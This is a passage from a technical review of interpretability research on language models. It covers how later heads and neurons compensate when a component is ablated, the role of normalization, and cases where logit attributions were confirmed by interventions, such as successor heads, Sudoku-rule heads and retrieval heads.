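| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | −0.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 |

Removing the core's signal takes away a direct contribution of 2, but the output falls by only 1.2, so the usual formula gives a self-repair of 0.8. If we reverse the signal, the later neuron starts to support the original answer. A researcher might then call the neuron a backup, although it follows the same rule in every case.

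### How well the law fits

The researchers chose directions whose output vectors favour or oppose words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold for other components, because the selection wasn't random.

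They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, with one slope and separate intercepts for true and false statements, then tested its predictions at +½ and −½. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. With a single shared intercept, Mistral's R² was −0.41, which is worse than always predicting the average.

This is good evidence that the responses are smooth, but it doesn't show that they are straight lines. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict the responses fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the line no longer applies.

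Two other results support the claim that the responses exist before any intervention. The neurons compared responded in the same direction in the base models as in the instruction-tuned models made from them. The size of a direction's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core's output vector, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, this match predicted a direction's contribution in the unmodified model about as well as it predicted the slope's size, and it didn't predict the slope's sign.

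### The law in the IOI task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and sentence pairs that swap the two names. Of the ten heads in the published IOI circuit that come after these two, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a negligible response in head 10.1. The other exception was head 11.10, whose response was curved. It seems to receive the name movers' influence largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

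The count of seven depends on the method for choosing replacement values. The method used for the true/false task gave reliable slopes for all ten heads, but less accurate predictions at the test doses.

A negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. Head 10.0 is a name mover that supports the right answer, and its slope is negative because it contributes more when the other two name movers contribute less. A backup head that gradually takes over would have a negative slope for the same reason. The law therefore doesn't distinguish heads that oppose the name movers from heads that do the same work, although only the opposing heads fit the description of compensation as released opposition.

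### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues present their law as that explanation, but it describes how a contribution changes with the dose, which is a different question from how the component produces the change. McDougall and colleagues' results show that negative and backup heads alter their contributions through opposite changes in attention.

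As a description, the law covers negative heads, opposing neurons and backup heads that respond gradually. It could also explain the noise in earlier studies, because compensation will vary if each prompt receives a different dose, even if every response is fixed. In the IOI task, mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

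We don't know whether this explains the noise on ordinary text. The dose isn't defined for the tokens Rushing and Nanda studied, because they have no matching sentence with the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one true/false task and the IOI task, both of which have exactly two competing answers.

### Two figures for normalization

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalization could explain their results. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, they measured how much each dose changed the size of the final stream, using 50 pairs of statements per model. They then calculated how much this change in size alone would have altered the contribution of one prominent neuron in each model. It explained at most 4.5% of the observed change, and in half the cases it predicted a change in the wrong direction. These neurons' contributions also went from negative to positive,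 which rescaling can't cause.

This seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two interventions can affect the stream's length differently. Ablating a head usually removes a write that lines up with the rest of the stream, which makes the stream shorter. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with one from the other statement, or with a more extreme value, which can leave the stream as long as before or lengthen it. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream got longer as they pushed the dose further below zero. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

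But the two figures would differ even for the same intervention, because the 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution. More importantly, Ahmad and colleagues' measure leaves out most of what normalization does. Rescaling compensates mainly by enlarging the whole remaining logit. To calculate $E$, they subtract one run from another at the same dose and with almost the same divisor, so everything the runs share cancels, including most of this enlargement.

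Their own measurements suggest that the missing part isn't always negligible. On false statements in Gemma, a dose of −1 enlarged the remaining contributions by 8%, and the margin in favour of the right verdict was 2.80. Without the enlargement, the margin would have been roughly 2.6, so normalization preserved about 0.2 of it.

The two results are compatible because normalization can restore a noticeable part of a head's direct effect after an ablation and still explain very little of why a particular neuron's contribution changes. To test how much the choice of intervention matters, a researcher could ablate a head, separately swap in its output from a matched prompt, and measure each effect twice, once with the normalization scale frozen and once with it recomputed.

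### A standing response or a switch

The dose account would be wrong about a component that has no connection to the core in the unmodified model and becomes active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such components elsewhere. Suppose two components both contribute nothing in the unmodified model and 0.8 when the core's signal is gone. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish them, but a dose of +½ can:

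| Dose | Standing response | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A standing response also changes slightly when the core's signal weakens slightly, including through natural variation between prompts, whereas a switch does nothing until the signal falls below some threshold.

The comparison has to use individual prompts, because averaging across prompts can make switches look like a smooth response. If a component switches on at a different dose for each prompt, and those doses are spread evenly between +1 and −1, its average contribution rises in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested their predictions against averages over 478 to 598 pairs per model, so their results rule out a switch with the same threshold on every prompt, but not one whose threshold varies.

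The same problem affects Gong and colleagues' finding that backup heads respond gradually as the name movers' outputs shrink, because that result is an average over eight heads. Measuring a single head on a single sentence at many closely spaced doses would avoid the averaging. A steady change would support the dose account, while a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise would mean that the head switches on.

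## Attributions that interventions confirmed

The name movers' attributions poorly predicted the effect of removing those heads, because other heads compensated. In several other cases, researchers inferred a component's function from its attributions, and interventions then supported their conclusions.

### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues first used the weights to look for heads that output the next item in a sequence. They took the first MLP layer's output for a single token, such as "Monday", and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. The head passed if "Tuesday" got a higher logit than any other day. They repeated this for eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, though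 not in every model they tested.

In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next best head. Gould and colleagues tested it on 128 passages from the Pile by ablating it and recording where the model's loss rose. They counted a case as successorship if the correct next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most. The table shows how much of the total rise in loss came from these cases:

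| Effect removed | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Successorship was the largest of the paper's four categories by both direct and total effect, so letting later components respond didn't change what the head is mainly useful for. But these figures are shares, which don't show how large the effects were. If later layers offset half of the head's contribution on every kind of prompt, the direct and total shares would still be identical.

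The table also helps clear up the confusing description of their method, which seemed to refer to an indirect effect. An appendix defines direct and indirect effects in the usual way, and the indirect shares are much lower, so the mistake was probably in the description and not in the experiment.

Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, and this head had the largest direct effect of any head on each one. They take this as evidence that the model needs the head for such lists. A large direct effect doesn't show that, since the name movers also have the largest direct effects in their task and GPT-2 small still performs well without them. Ablating the head on these prompts and letting later components respond would test the claim.

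On ordinary text, the head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The sequence test couldn't have revealed this, because it used only tokens that have a successor.

### Heads and neurons that apply the rules of Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku requires each digit to appear exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. The model has one token for each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

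Several heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one group of rows or columns, or to one box. Their attributions, averaged over many puzzles, follow the rules of the game. For example, a head that attends to a column lowers the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in it if the column already contains a 7, and raises them if it doesn't.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced three heads' outputs with their averages at the point where the model has read the clues but not yet placed a digit. They then measured the change in the logits of illegal placements:

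| Head | Attends to | Change where the head attends | Change in a similar region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The last column matters because these are raw logits, which could all have risen together. Later layers could have compensated for the ablation, but illegal placements still became more likely relative to the control. The test didn't check whether the logits of legal placements fell, which is the other half of what the attributions showed, or compare the size of the changes with the attributions.

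Kniazev and Fijalkow also found 91 neurons in the final MLP layer that detect when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. Each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons. Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the unembedding directions gave an average of +3.00 for all nine placements in its cell and −0.02 for other empty cells.

Each neuron contributes almost nothing to the difference between two digits in the same cell, but it strongly favours that cell over others. It therefore affects which cell the model fills next. The correct digit already ranked first in its cell 98.77% of the time before the final MLP layer, so earlier components have usually determined the digit.

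The ablation used 1,000 boards on which at least two cells had only one possible digit. Mean-ablating the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

This confirms which cell the neurons support, but 11.4 is almost four times the projected 3.00, and no later component could have amplified the neurons' output. The most likely reason is that the projection uses only the weights, not the neuron's activation. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe 3.00 as the boost from an active neuron, but it makes more sense as the boost per unit of activation. An activation about 3.8 above average would then explain the result, which is plausible because they selected neurons whose average activation rose by at least 3 when one digit remained. The small rise for the other cell may come from the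 final normalization.

### Retrieval heads and the circularity objection

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses attributions to find heads that retrieve answers from a long text. The test hides a relevant statement among 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that requires understanding the statement, not just matching its words. For example, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write the name "Yuki".

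The score uses the split of a head's attribution by source token. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution from position $j$ to the answer's logit (without the final divisor), $R$ is the set of positions in the relevant statement, and $N$ is the total number of positions, then the score is

$$\sum_{j \in R} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|R|}{N - |R|} \sum_{j \notin R} \phi_j$$

The second term is the average contribution of stretches of the same length elsewhere in the text. Subtracting it removes any push toward the answer that the head gets equally from every position.

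The researchers ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads and tested the model on 800 new questions. They measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Heads ablated | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention weight, using the same contrast | 0.148 |
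| Top 50 by an earlier test for literal copying | 0.292 |

Ablating random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. Selecting heads using their projection onto the answer, rather than attention weights alone, clearly helped in three of six models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 or more heads did more damage when the researchers chose them by attention weights.

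The researchers also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads whose large contributions to the answer come mainly from irrelevant parts of the text. This did no more damage than ablating random heads. The result addresses the objection that ablating the selected heads is a circular test. The method selects heads that write in the answer's direction, so removing them lowers the answer's logit by construction, whether or not they retrieve anything. If that were the whole explanation, ablating the heads with the most negative scores should have done similar damage, because they also contribute heavily to the answer.

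This control is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the relevant statement also gets a negative score, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. Second, the ablation replaced only the head's query with an average, which made the head spread its attention without regard to content but left its value and output matrices working. A head that gathers support for the answer from across the text might therefore lose little of its contribution.

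But the same detail makes the main result more convincing. A head that pushed toward the answer wherever it attended would also have kept most of its contribution after the ablation. The top 50 heads did not, so their contribution must depend on where they attend.

Results on other tasks are further evidence against circularity. Ablating the top heads left the models' factual recall and arithmetic near normal, so these heads don't simply support whatever the right answer is. On a separate test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the same ablation lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08.

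The evidence applies to the heads as a group. When the researchers patched heads one at a time in two models, only two or three of the ten highest-scoring heads were among the ten with the largest effects. Some high-scoring heads may have backups, and others may not matter at all.

### Predicting the effect of removing a set of heads

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether attributions predict the effects of interventions. In their experiment, changing the number of Bs and Cs in a string shifts Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words, which they call the count effect. A head's attribution here is the change in its contribution between the two counts.

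For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, 500 sets of heads were sampled and the attributions in each set were added up. These sums had a correlation of 0.841 to 0.923 with how much of the count effect disappeared when the set was zeroed, and of 0.755 to 0.884 with the effect of patching in the heads' average outputs from the opposite count.

These correlations are high for attributions that ignore the final normalization and everything later layers do. But a correlation doesn't measure accuracy, and Li and colleagues say that their result doesn't bound the error or guarantee the right ranking.

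They also compared two ways of choosing heads. The first takes the heads with the largest attributions, and the second starts from an attribution shortlist and searches for the best set by intervening. The table gives the share of the count effect that zeroing each set removed, and how closely patching reproduced the effect, where 1 is an exact match.

| Order of symbols | Heads in each set | Removed: attribution | Removed: search | Patching match: attribution | Patching match: search |
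|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.974 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.716 | 0.823 |

Removing the sets of heads chosen using attribution alone reduced the effect slightly more than removing the sets found by the search. Removing random sets from the same layers reduced it by only 2% to 7%. The search's sets did better at patching, which was half of what the search optimized. Attribution was therefore a good guide to which heads to remove, but less useful for finding heads that could reproduce the effect.

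With the Bs first, each method identified a single head, and the different scores suggest that the two heads were different. If so, zeroing either head removes more than 90% of the count effect, so the two effects can't be separate shares of the total. One head may affect the count partly through the other.

### What these cases have in common

Most of these components have their effect at the position where the model makes its prediction, which is also where attribution measures them. Li and colleagues checked this by intervening on their selected heads at the symbol positions instead, and this removed at most 6% of the count effect.

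A head doesn't seem to need to be close to the output for interventions to confirm its attribution. The successor head is about halfway through its model, and the Sudoku heads are in layers 4 to 6 of eight. Confirmation depends on whether later components undo or replace what the head writes, which we can't tell from the attribution.

The researchers also compared contributions between conditions, such as when a digit is present or absent, or when a head reads the relevant statement or other text. A constant push toward a token, like that of L0H2 in GELU-4L, cancels out in these comparisons.

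The confirmed claims are mostly about which tokens a component supports or which components matter most. None of the studies shows that an attribution accurately predicts the size of an ablation's effect for individual heads on individual prompts. Researchers also tend to follow up on heads with large and easily interpreted attributions, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often attributions hold.

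### Another method with the same name

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses the name "direct logit attribution" for activation patching, which patches each component and measures how much the logit changes. This measures a total effect when later components recompute, so the paper's finding that the method finds poor circuits only seems to contradict these results.

The two methods can give very different results, as they do for the S-inhibition heads, so the poor circuits in *Explaining the Explainer* aren't evidence about projecting writes onto unembedding directions. Readers can quickly tell which method a paper uses by checking whether the method needs a separate run for every component.

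### Matching each claim to a check

Suppose we think a head, H, supplies the answer to prompts like "The capital of France is". We measure the output as the correct capital's logit minus another capital's logit. The following steps test four claims about H, using made-up numbers.

1. **H writes the correct capital.** Compute H's attribution on many countries, using each capital equally often as the right and the wrong answer so that fixed preferences cancel. Suppose the average is 1.5 and the attribution is positive for nearly every country. If it were positive only when the answer is "Paris", H would just favour "Paris".

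2. **H's write directly affects the output.** Use path patching to replace H's write with its average only in the final stream, with every other write unchanged and the normalization recomputed. Suppose the logit difference falls by 1.6. The average write favours neither capital, so this should be close to the attribution, and a large gap would mean that H acts partly through the normalization scale.

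3. **The model depends on H.** Ablate H and let later components respond, using at least two kinds of replacement. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.6 with mean ablation and 0.7 with resample ablation. The model then depends on H much less than the attribution suggests. If zero ablation gave 1.4, the extra drop would probably come from removing a constant that later layers rely on, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model needs H's information about capitals.

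4. **Other components can replace H.** Compute every later component's attribution again after the mean ablation. Suppose another head, K, rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Ablate K alone and then both heads together. If K alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1 and the pair lowers it by 1.5, the joint effect is more than twice the sum of the separate effects (0.7), so K is a backup for H.

Each check needs a control, such as other heads from the same layer or an output that H shouldn't affect. The prompts used to test H should also differ from those used to choose it, because a head chosen for its large attribution on a few prompts will usually have a smaller one on new prompts.

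The third check is worth doing even for components with small attributions, because the first two would miss components like the S-inhibition heads.
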